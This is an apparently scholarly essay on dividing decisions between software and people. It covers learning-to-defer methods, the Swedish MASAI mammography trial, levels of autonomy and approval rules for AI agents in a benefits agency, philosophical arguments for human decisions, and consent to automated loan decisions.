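Here p is the probability that the software's best answer is right, e is the probability that the caseworker would get this claim wrong, and c is the cost of her time. If c is 0.03, the agency thinks she should review a hundred claims only if doing so prevents more than three wrong decisions.

Engineers have long built systems that decline to answer when they are unsure, a technique called rejection learning. It sets one fixed penalty for declining. If that penalty is 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the system answers only when it is at least 80 per cent confident. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this ignores who gets the case next. They imagine software that detects skin cancer but does badly with melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would pass these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the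 patient is better off with the software's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore train the system on the combined results of the software and the person, including the person's mistakes, and call this learning to defer. Rejection learning is the special case of this method in which the person does equally well on every decision.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add "pass it on" to the software's list of possible answers. They train it on past cases for which they know both the truth and the expert's judgement. If the expert was wrong about a case, training rewards the software only for giving the correct answer a high weight. If the expert was right, it also rewards a high weight for passing the case on. In symbols, training minimises

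−log(weight of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(weight of passing on)

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the weight of each answer becomes its true probability divided by 1 plus the expert's probability of being right. The weight of passing on becomes the expert's probability of being right divided by the same number. Suppose a claim has a 64 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and caseworkers get 84 per cent of such claims right. Fraud then gets a weight of 0.64/1.84, or 0.35, no fraud gets 0.20, and passing on gets 0.46. Passing on wins, as it should, because the caseworker is more likely to be right. (This version leaves out the cost of asking, which Mozannar and Sontag say is easy to add.)

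A simpler approach would be to train the model by itself, estimate separately how often staff are right, and compare that with how often the model is right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose caseworkers are excellent with self-employed claimants, whose records follow complicated patterns. A simple model trained on all claims has to fit both the self-employed and everyone else, and may be mediocre at both. If the agency trains the model and the deferral rule together, self-employed claims can go to the caseworkers and the model can learn the remaining claims well.

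An agency that has bought finished software usually can't retrain it, but it can use the software's scores. CoDoC, a deferral system for medical imaging, uses confidence scores from a predictive AI, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which presents a similar system for liver disease. Similarly, the benefits agency could thoroughly investigate a sample of past claims, sort them by fraud score, and compare how often the software and the caseworkers were wrong at each score level. The figures here are invented and include a penalty of 3 percentage points for asking a caseworker.

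| Fraud score | Claims a day | Software wrong | Caseworker wrong | Caseworker wrong plus cost of asking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 3,000 | 2% | 6% | 9% | Software |
| 21–40 | 750 | 16% | 14% | 17% | Software |
| 41–70 | 250 | 36% | 16% | 19% | Caseworker |
| 71–100 | 1,000 | 4% | 10% | 13% | Software |

The software alone would make 310 wrong decisions a day. Caseworkers alone would make 425, even if they spent nearly seven minutes on each claim, which four people don't have time to do. Dividing the claims between them this way reduces the total to 260, so the arrangement achieves complementarity.

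The caseworkers are slightly more accurate than the software at scores of 21 to 40, but if the software passed on those 750 claims too, they would have to review 1,000 claims at about 100 seconds each. This would prevent 15 mistakes a day if they stayed as accurate as before, but they probably wouldn't. The penalty for asking therefore reflects how little time reviewers have, and an agency can raise it until the software passes on only as many claims as its staff can read properly.

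Studies with medical images suggest that such a division can work. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared several arrangements for finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. When the AI read each X-ray first and deferred to a physician if it was uncertain, accuracy was 86.9 per cent, against 84.7 per cent for the AI alone and 80.8 per cent for the physician alone. The AI could decide up to 79 per cent of cases. When the physician read first and deferred to the AI if uncertain, accuracy was 82.4 per cent. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage over the AI alone is uncertain, but having the AI read first clearly saves physicians' time.

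### Where deferral fails

A deferral rule catches only mistakes made with low confidence. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes a method that makes better use of uncertainty. When looking for fluid around the lungs, it cut the share of patients passed on from 69 to 36 per cent, with no loss on a standard measure of accuracy. But the paper also describes tests in which many patients received a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. In the benefits table, the software is wrong on 60 of the 3,000 claims with the lowest scores, and no caseworker sees them.

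Mammography shows how large this blind spot can be. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one. Only about 45 per cent of these women had received the AI's highest risk score, so a rule that gave extra attention to the highest scores would have passed over the rest. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case a second radiologist would have missed them too.

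The software's error rates can also change after the agency has measured them. A new law might bring in claimants unlike any in the training data, or the supplier might release an update. In the same mammography study, the newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent for the older one. This is an improvement, but it means the same threshold selects different patients after an update. Changes for the worse can go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model whose poor performance had not come to light in routine clinical use. In an independent test, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

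Reviewers' error rates, which are part of the formula, can also change. If the caseworkers' error rate for scores of 41 to 70 rose from 16 to 34 per cent at the end of a long day, passing those claims on would no longer be worthwhile. Deferral itself could contribute to the rise by leaving reviewers only difficult cases. Researchers are now working on deferral to changing experts, for instance in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). An agency would first need to measure each reviewer's accuracy hour by hour, and few reviewers will welcome that.

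Finally, deferral can treat groups unequally even if the software doesn't. Suppose the software is equally unsure about claims from native speakers and recent immigrants, but caseworkers wrongly decide 10 per cent of the native speakers' claims and 40 per cent of the immigrants'. If the software refers both groups to caseworkers at the same rate, immigrants get worse decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest that a less biased system should defer less often for the group that the decision-maker treats badly. In training, they also penalise differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. This made the combined decisions more accurate or fairer in their experiments, but they simulated the biased decision-makers. In a real agency, the people whom staff treat worst would be the least likely to have a person decide their claims. The proposal may reduce errors while the agency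 retrains or replaces those caseworkers, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of dividing work by risk comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists and the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers.

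Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 per cent with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists switched on these marks only after reading the image without them. They had instructions to recall the highest-risk 1 per cent of women for further tests, unless the finding was obviously false. If the software failed to score a mammogram, it went to standard double reading.

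The researchers expected standard reading to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and they set a safety limit in advance that let them halt the trial if AI-supported reading found as few as 3. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without among the first 80,000 women, so the trial continued. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, then reported detection and workload for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

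| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
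| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers, most of the additional ones small and invasive. Because a screening method can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, the researchers had made interval cancers the main outcome. They had decided beforehand to accept an increase of at most 20 per cent in these cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The upper end was just within the limit, so the trial showed that AI support was not unacceptably worse by this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

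The risk scores sorted the women well. Among the first 40,000 or so women screened with AI support, 208 of the 244 cancers were in the group with a score of 10, where one in every 14 mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis. In the group with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read 30,464 mammograms and found six cancers, or about one in 5,000.

Letting the AI clear that group by itself would remove about two thirds of the remaining readings, but it would also miss up to six cancers that radiologists would have found. MASAI didn't test this step. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would too. Radiologists also overruled the software often, recalling only about 39 per cent of the women in the highest-risk 1 per cent. Hernström and colleagues credit this for the low number of false alarms.

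The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the work. The radiologists also saw the marks and the risk scores, and the researchers hoped the scores would make them more alert with high-risk mammograms and less prone to false alarms with low-risk ones. Two earlier non-randomised studies that used AI in other ways found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers. The MASAI radiologists were mostly very experienced and used one brand of scanner and one AI system, so other programmes may get different results. The trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

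### Certainty and moral weight

MASAI could divide the work by risk because the women with high scores were also those with the most to lose from a missed cancer. In other decisions, the software can be confident about a serious case and uncertain about a minor one. Suppose two employers have reported a mother's wages and the records agree, so the software gives a 99 per cent probability that she was overpaid and proposes stopping her benefits in the week her baby is due. Another claim contains a £3 discrepancy that could be a typing error, and the software gives a 50 per cent probability of overpayment. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a caseworker would send the £3 discrepancy for review and stop the mother's benefits automatically.

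The agency could try to solve this by giving serious mistakes a greater loss in the formula. That helps if caseworkers are more accurate than the software, because a serious claim then justifies more of their time, but it has the opposite effect if the software is more accurate. Suppose the software gets 1 per cent of such claims wrong and caseworkers get 5 per cent wrong. If the loss from each mistake rises from 1 to 100, the expected loss per claim rises from 0.01 to 1 for the software and from 0.05 to 5 for caseworkers, so the software's advantage in the formula grows. The formula compares only how well each would decide, so any other reason for involving a person, such as giving the mother someone who can listen to her and delay the suspension, needs a separate rule.

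Cheng and Cheng, writing about AI agents, would call in a person for actions with a large impact as well as for low confidence and for cases unlike those the system knows. The benefits agency could turn this into a rule with two parts:

1. If a claim belongs to a class that the agency has listed in advance as needing a person, it goes to a person whatever the software's confidence.
2. Any other claim goes to a person if the software's expected loss exceeds the caseworker's plus the cost of asking.

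What belongs on the list depends on what gives a decision moral weight, which is the subject of the next section. Some serious circumstances won't appear in the data, so claimants and staff also need a way to add a claim to the list.

The list of claims that people must decide also has to fit the agency's capacity. If it covers 150 claims a day, four reviewers can still take 100 uncertain ones and spend nearly seven minutes on each claim. If it covers 1,000, the agency needs 16 reviewers to give the listed claims the same time. With only four, each listed claim gets about 100 seconds, and no time is left for the uncertain ones. An agency that considers a fifth of its decisions too serious for software should either hire enough people to make them or make fewer such decisions.

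### Systems that act in many steps

The software discussed so far gives one answer per claim. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions, using other programs as tools. A benefits agent might request bank records, correct an address, draft a letter, send it and stop a payment. Small error rates add up over such a series. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task has about a 60 per cent chance of being error-free.

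Researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for agents, much as Sheridan and Verplank did for underwater vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the agent, and a collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it, an approver decides only on risky or blocked steps, and an observer can only watch and switch the agent off. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still have an operator. As with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, a single level may not describe the whole job. For example, the benefits agent could have an observer while it gathers records and an approver when it stops payments.

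In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define levels of autonomy by how much an AI model controls what a program does. At the lower levels, the model chooses between paths a programmer has written. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They conclude that agents at this top level should not be developed. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, because an agent's mistakes can then spread further before anyone can intervene.

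Growing risk doesn't by itself show where to stop, since the benefits may grow too, and the people an agent replaces also make mistakes. Critics could fairly ask for a comparison of risks and benefits at each level of autonomy. But the argument for a limit is persuasive for decisions about individuals, because accepting it gives up so little. A benefits agency doesn't need software that can rewrite its own limits, and a claimant would struggle to challenge a decision if nobody knew beforehand what the software could do.

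Singapore published a framework for autonomous agents in January 2026 that falls between constant supervision and full autonomy. According to an opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, it calls for human approval only at critical and irreversible steps. Between these steps, the agent works within technical limits on what it may do and where, while "watchdog" agents monitor its behaviour and raise an alarm if it deviates. People then have few enough decisions to consider each one properly, which is also why passing 250 claims to them works better than passing 5,000.

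Irreversible steps are hard to identify in advance. The agency can restart a payment, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. If the agent changes a claimant's address by mistake and then mails her a warning letter, she may miss the deadline for an appeal, even though the address would have taken a minute to correct. Approval rules therefore need to cover sequences of steps, and the agency should treat a step as irreversible if the claimant can't recover from its effects, even if the agency can reverse the change in its database.

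The agent also shouldn't decide when it needs approval. Cheng and Cheng move approvals out of the agent's program into a separate component, which finds the right official, shows her the proposed action and returns her answer. In their design, however, the agent still has to send the request. Limits set in advance work only if the system keeps to them, so it would be safer if the payment system required a valid approval before stopping any payment.

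Interviews with people who already supervise agents suggest that anticipatory oversight will be only part of the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*; 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and when code was hard to review, some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Caseworkers know less about software and have no equivalent tests for whether a suspension was fair, so they will probably find overseeing agents harder.

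### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Cheng and Cheng suggest that a kind of action may be safe to automate if people repeatedly approve it, and that frequent overrides may call for tighter limits. Overrides are useful warnings, but approvals are weak evidence of safety because reviewers with automation bias would approve bad decisions too. An agency that relied on approvals could give the system more autonomy where its reviewers pay the least attention.

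Thoroughly reinvestigating a random sample of decisions gives better evidence. If the agency checks 300 of the claims that the software decided alone and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. If each check takes an hour, doing five a day would take 60 working days and leave the reviewers about five and a half minutes for each claim passed to them. But a sample of 300 gives little evidence about small groups. If 15 of the claims came from self-employed people and all 15 decisions were right, the error rate for the self-employed could still be as high as 18 per cent. The agency would have to check extra claims from any group it has reason to worry about.

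The agency should also write down beforehand what would make it withdraw autonomy, as the MASAI researchers did with their safety limit. Reasons might include too many errors in the sample, overall or for one group, or a rise in successful appeals. A software update or a change in the benefit rules should at least suspend the permission until the agency has repeated its tests. It makes sense to withdraw autonomy faster than to widen it, because families can lose their homes after a month of wrongful suspensions, whereas delaying automation by a month takes some staff time.

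The agency can withdraw the software only if people can take over its work. If it stopped relying on the software entirely, its four reviewers would again have 20 seconds for each claim, and it would need 80 reviewers to give each claim nearly seven minutes. It could keep some trained staff in other jobs and recall them when needed, or arrange for payments to continue while claims wait. Otherwise, it will be under pressure to leave the software running even after the sample shows that it shouldn't.

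## Which decisions should be kept for people?

The benefits agency needs to justify its list of claims that must go to a person, and it could do so in two very different ways. It could argue that software decides such claims badly, or that software shouldn't decide them even if it decides them well. Solove and Matsumi (2024) combine the two arguments when they write that algorithms are not yet ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and might never be.

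To separate objections about quality from objections of principle, imagine new software that makes half as many mistakes as the caseworkers, in both serious and trivial cases and for every group of claimants. Some people would stop objecting because their concern was the quality of the decisions. That concern is valid until better software arrives. Anyone who would still object needs an argument of principle.

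We can only count mistakes if there is a right answer, though. Solove and Matsumi also argue that automation relies too much on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Even if software could predict overpayments perfectly, for example, its predictions wouldn't determine whether to stop a pregnant woman's income.

### Five arguments of principle

Suppose the agency really did overpay the mother whose benefits the software would stop in the week her baby is due. She had taken extra work to save for a flat away from a violent partner, and she told nobody.

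The argument from respect starts from the premises that a serious decision is a way of treating someone, whatever its result, and that treating someone with respect requires understanding what is at stake for her. If software can't understand that, it can't show her respect, however accurate it is. But a caseworker who approves four hundred suspensions a day doesn't understand it either. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down, on grounds of human dignity, a law that let the authorities shoot down a hijacked plane. The court objected to treating people as objects, which human officials can also do. The argument therefore supports a decision by someone who pays attention to the case, and few agencies can promise that for every claim.

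Individual justice is the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it, because statistical models work by generalising. For example, a caseworker who hears a mother's reason for working can see that it matters, even if no rule covers it. Geddes (2022) similarly contrasts the law's careful evaluation of an individual with predictions that get their authority from whole populations, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*.

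People generalise too, and a caseworker who has seen many liars may not believe the mother. Binns's argument requires only that a person can notice when a generalisation doesn't fit. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) accepts that data-driven rules have exceptions but doesn't reserve decisions for people. It proposes judging such rules by how far they are tailored to individuals, how uncertain they remain and how much harm they could do. Under this approach, an agency could automate small deductions but refuse to stop someone's whole income on the same evidence.

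Mercy means sparing someone a consequence that the rules rightly impose. The agency might let the mother start repaying next year, although nothing entitles her to the delay. Programming the software to waive every fiftieth penalty would create a lottery, and adding a waiver for women about to give birth would create another rule. Mercy seems to require someone who is free to respond to this particular person. Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, so it can't support a right to a human decision. That is true, but an agency can still have good reason to keep mercy possible. The drawback is that officials who are free to be kind to this mother are also free to be kind only to claimants who remind them of themselves.

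The argument from answerability is that when a decision takes away someone's income, a person owes them reasons, and that person must take responsibility for the reasons and be open to changing the decision in response to a reply. Software can produce an explanation but can't take responsibility for it. The argument still allows software to propose the decision, provided that an official examines the proposal, adopts it as her own, defends it to the person affected and has the power to reverse it.

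Finally, some decisions depend on values about which reasonable people disagree, such as how much hardship the agency may cause to recover public money. If people whom the public can hold to account should settle such disagreements, then a programmer shouldn't settle them by choosing a threshold. This argument is mainly about who writes the rules, because caseworkers aren't elected either, and forty caseworkers applying their own views on hardship would treat similar mothers differently.

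### Huq's challenge

Huq asks whether considerations like these justify a general right to a human decision when the state grants benefits or uses coercion. Because people build every system, every system would already satisfy a right to some human involvement. He therefore considers a right to human judgement after the software has classified a particular person, and finds no sufficient reason to grant it.

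Catherine Taylor's case is the hardest one for Huq's view. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right has to be judged by all the errors it prevents and causes. His main example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm, were no longer binding. Differences between judges then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

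He also doubts that the right people would appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Ten of those 50 appeal, and so do 100 rightly refused applicants who have more money or confidence. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of the good appeals and 20 per cent of the bad ones corrects 8 errors and makes 20 new ones. If the software ignores a relevant factor, Huq would rather the agency add it for everyone, because correcting one applicant's decision doesn't fix the software for the next.

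On dignity, he points out that a hearing can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger discusses your failings and may simply dislike you. Some people might therefore prefer a machine.

Huq's alternative is a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the claims with a 70 per cent fraud score turn out to be fraudulent. A program that gave every claimant the average fraud rate as a score would be calibrated but useless. Huq means something broader, which includes due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes it as a claim to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument, not to a correct decision. Under this right, Taylor could demand that the authorities test and repair the background check.

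This would help future applicants more than a single appeal would, but it might leave Taylor without a home. Huq argues that an error alone doesn't wrong her, since criminal courts also accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those courts let the people they convict appeal. His evidence that human review adds errors is also more one-sided than the evidence on the Allegheny screeners and the knee MRI clinicians.

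Huq makes two concessions that narrow the disagreement. He admits he may have no complete answer to the view that the law's claim on a citizen's allegiance rests on her taking part as an equal. He also distinguishes predictions from findings about the past. Suppose 90 per cent of claimants with a certain pattern of payments have committed fraud. That figure would be the same even if a particular claimant with that pattern were innocent, but an accurate record of her wages would be different. Huq accepts that such statistical evidence is a weaker basis for blame and deterrence, but thinks this weakness matters little because most state uses of machine learning are predictions. Findings of benefit fraud are an important exception. Even there, the distinction supports a rule about evidence rather than about who decides, since software can read wage records too.

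Huq also says that machines shouldn't make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. That would keep many decisions for people, but he bases it on what the technology can't do, which could change. He himself suggests that the limit on causal questions might be overcome within a decade. If software came to judge moral questions well, his position would give no reason to refuse it, though the arguments from respect and answerability still might.

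### The case for the algorithm

Defenders of algorithms begin with the flaws in human decisions. Mullainathan, an economist, describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. Psychologists call this variation noise. Judges also make predictable mistakes, releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

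The best-known evidence comes from a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who used records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict risk from information available to the judge at the bail hearing, then tested it on cases not used in training. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear in court.

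In a simulation, ranking defendants by the algorithm's predictions reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to appear. The figures use this measure because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear. The researchers found that a city could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

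Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the simulation used the behavior of released defendants with similar records as a stand-in. But a judge may have jailed one man and released another with an identical record because the first had threatened a witness in the corridor. The simulation would then underestimate the risk of releasing the first man, which would make the algorithm look better than it is.

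The researchers therefore also used differences between judges, who received broadly similar cases. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the algorithm can choose which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, picking those it considers riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 80, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. The algorithm did better in this comparison too. But the method only tests jailing people whom a lenient judge released. Much of the promised fall in the jail population depends on releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed, which the method can't test.

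The study is good evidence that judges rank risks badly, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a courtroom, where judges can ignore the algorithm's ranking. Algorithms also differ, and in the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool alone would have done worse than the judge alone. The study's two headline figures are alternative uses of the same gain. A city could reduce crime, jail fewer people or do some of each, but predictions can't determine which it should choose.

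### If keeping the decision costs lives

Suppose that 100 patients a year die while waiting for a transplant when doctors choose who gets each organ, and that 90 would die if software chose. Supporters of the software can say that ten people die each year so that the rest can have a human decision. Some legal scholars go further and would sometimes make automation compulsory where it outperforms people. Huq describes a real case from 2018, when the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

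Defenders of human decisions can reply that societies already let people die to uphold a principle. For example, surgeons may not take a kidney from an unwilling healthy person, even to save a life. But this rule protects the healthy person from being used for someone else's benefit. Ranking patients with software doesn't use anyone in that way, so the comparison works only if being ranked by a machine is a similarly serious wrong.

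It also matters who bears the added risk when a person decides instead of an algorithm. If a patient wants a doctor to decide and bears that risk herself, respect for her seems to favour giving her the choice. In a bail case, the defendant gets the human hearing, but a stranger may be the victim of a crime that better prediction would have prevented. When a doctor chooses one patient to receive an organ, another patient always goes without it.

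A small loss of accuracy seems acceptable in exchange for a hearing and an answer, but ten deaths a year is a very great loss. Often no such loss is necessary, because most of the arguments of principle can be satisfied without a person making the choice in every case. Doctors can hear a patient, explain her place in the queue and help write the rules while software does the ranking. The exception is the strictest version of the argument from respect, on which being judged by something that can't understand you is wrong in itself. Its supporters have to say how many deaths would be too many.

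### What people want

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked people how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make various life-changing decisions. In each of the first four studies, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read about either a person or a machine and rated the acceptability from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides |
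|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who died | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that missed a terrorist and killed four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the last two cases, participants were told the outcome and that both deciders had made the same choice, so they weren't simply expecting the machine to choose differently. The aversion remained in further studies where the decision turned out well. This suggests that many people object to machines making such decisions even when the machines decide well.

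The descriptions may have exaggerated the effect. Participants in the surgery and missile studies read that the machine totally lacked emotional compassion, while the doctor and the officer had plenty. But the parole study included no such statement and still found a larger difference than the surgery study. The human doctor also scored below the middle of the scale, so people were uneasy about anyone making that decision without the parents.

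Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Participants who thought the machine had less of a mind also found its decisions less acceptable. But making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion, which counts against a perceived lack of feeling as the main cause. Limiting the machine to advice did reduce the aversion. Stressing the machine's greater expertise also reduced it, but only when the researchers made the advantage very obvious.

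Other work suggests that these attitudes aren't fixed. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) found that preferences depended on whether people had already encountered computers making such decisions. Some experiments that imitated this experience made people more willing to accept such decisions. A later paper by Laakasuo, described in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to protect a patient's autonomy by disobeying orders. If that result holds up, people react to what a machine does as well as to the fact that it is a machine.

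Huq expects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children. He may be right, but people can get used to bad treatment too. Surveys are better evidence of whether people will accept a system than of whether they should. An agency still has a practical reason to take surveys seriously, because claimants who reject a system's authority may stop cooperating with it.

### Four decisions compared

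Severity, irreversibility, contested values and the need to hear the person affected are all plausible signs that a decision is morally weighty, but they have different implications. Severity makes accuracy more important, which can favour using software. Irreversibility is a reason to complete any checks before the decision takes effect. Contested values are a reason to have accountable people write the rule. Only the need to hear the person affected is a clear reason to involve a human in the individual case.

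| Decision | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Where are the contested values? | Need to hear the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Usually low | Yes, with a refund | Mostly in the rule | Only if she has an excuse |
| Loan | Moderate, sometimes high | Partly, if she can borrow elsewhere in time | Mostly in the rule | When her record is misleading |
| Removal of a child | Very high | Never completely | In the rule and in each case | Essential |
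| Organ allocation | Life or death | No | Almost all in the rule | For facts and wishes |

Software can issue a parking fine on its own. If the driver stopped on a yellow line because her passenger was having a seizure, she needs someone who can listen and cancel the fine, but she can wait a week for that. A £70 fine is serious for someone with £20 left until payday, though, so the council should hear requests for more time to pay as well as reasons to cancel.

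A loan decision is mainly a prediction of repayment, so it suits software, provided that accountable people limit what information the software may use. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while caring for her dying father and has paid on time ever since. The model's data include the missed payments but not the reason for them. A loan officer can ask what happened and judge whether it is likely to happen again. Most applicants don't need this conversation, so the bank could offer it to those it refuses. It should also record whether applicants approved this way repay, in case its officers are lending to persuasive people who don't.

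The removal of a child has all four marks. A score may help social workers decide which family to visit first, but a prediction of harm can't settle how much risk justifies breaking up a family. A legislature could settle part of that question by setting a threshold, such as a 20 per cent chance of serious injury, but the risk would still depend on what the family does next. A father might move out or a grandmother move in, and somebody has to propose this, hear the answer and judge whether to believe it. Someone who can still change the plan also owes the parents and the child an explanation. This is the strongest of the four cases for a human decision, although people make terrible mistakes here, both by removing children who should have stayed and by leaving children who should have been removed. If software predicted serious injuries much better than social workers do, the people deciding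 should have to consider its prediction and explain any departure from it.

The consequences of organ allocation are at least as severe and irreversible, yet much of it suits software because people can choose the rule and leave software to apply it. Suppose one liver is available for two patients. Without it, Anna has a 60 per cent chance of dying this year and Ben has a 20 per cent chance. With it, Anna would gain about 3 years of life and Ben about 12. A rule that puts the sickest first gives the liver to Anna, and a rule that maximises years of life gives it to Ben. Data cannot show which rule is right, so people who answer to the public should choose it, after hearing from patients and doctors.

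Once the public has chosen the rule, there is little reason to let each doctor choose again. Anna's doctor has heard Anna but has never met Ben, so software that applies the rule to both of them is more impartial. The public also keeps control of the question it most needs to decide. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one.

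The people who choose the rule also have to control settings that look technical. If the software counts only the first five years after a transplant, Ben's gain shrinks from 12 years to 5, and his advantage over Anna falls from 9 years to 2. A programmer might choose five years because the records go back no further, and unintentionally move many older patients up the list. Doctors also have to be able to halt an allocation when the facts change, for example if Ben develops an infection overnight or decides against the operation. But they shouldn't be able to use that power to give Anna the liver because her doctor thinks she deserves it more.

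## Can a person consent to an automated decision?

An automated decision that would be objectionable if imposed might be acceptable to a person who agrees to it. In medicine, for example, consent distinguishes an operation from an assault. Organisations that automate decisions therefore have good reason to ask for consent, and sometimes they do so with only a tick box.

### A box on a loan form

The fullest account of consent comes from medical ethics. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* lists seven elements, following the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The person must be competent and decide voluntarily. She must be told what matters to the decision, be given a recommended plan, and understand both. She must then decide and authorise the plan.

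Suppose Priya, a nurse, applies online for a £6,000 loan to replace the car she drives to her night shifts. She ticks a box labelled "I agree to an automated assessment of my application", and ten seconds later the lender refuses her.

Priya has the capacity to consent, but the form would also have accepted a tick from someone in a manic episode, whereas a loan officer might have noticed the person's condition. Disclosure is poor because she learns that software will decide, but not which data it uses or how often it refuses people who would have repaid. Her tick doesn't show that she understood even that much. A doctor can at least ask patients to explain an operation in their own words. Yet *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), a study of US consent law, cites research in which most patients didn't understand what they had been told, even after careful efforts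 to inform them.

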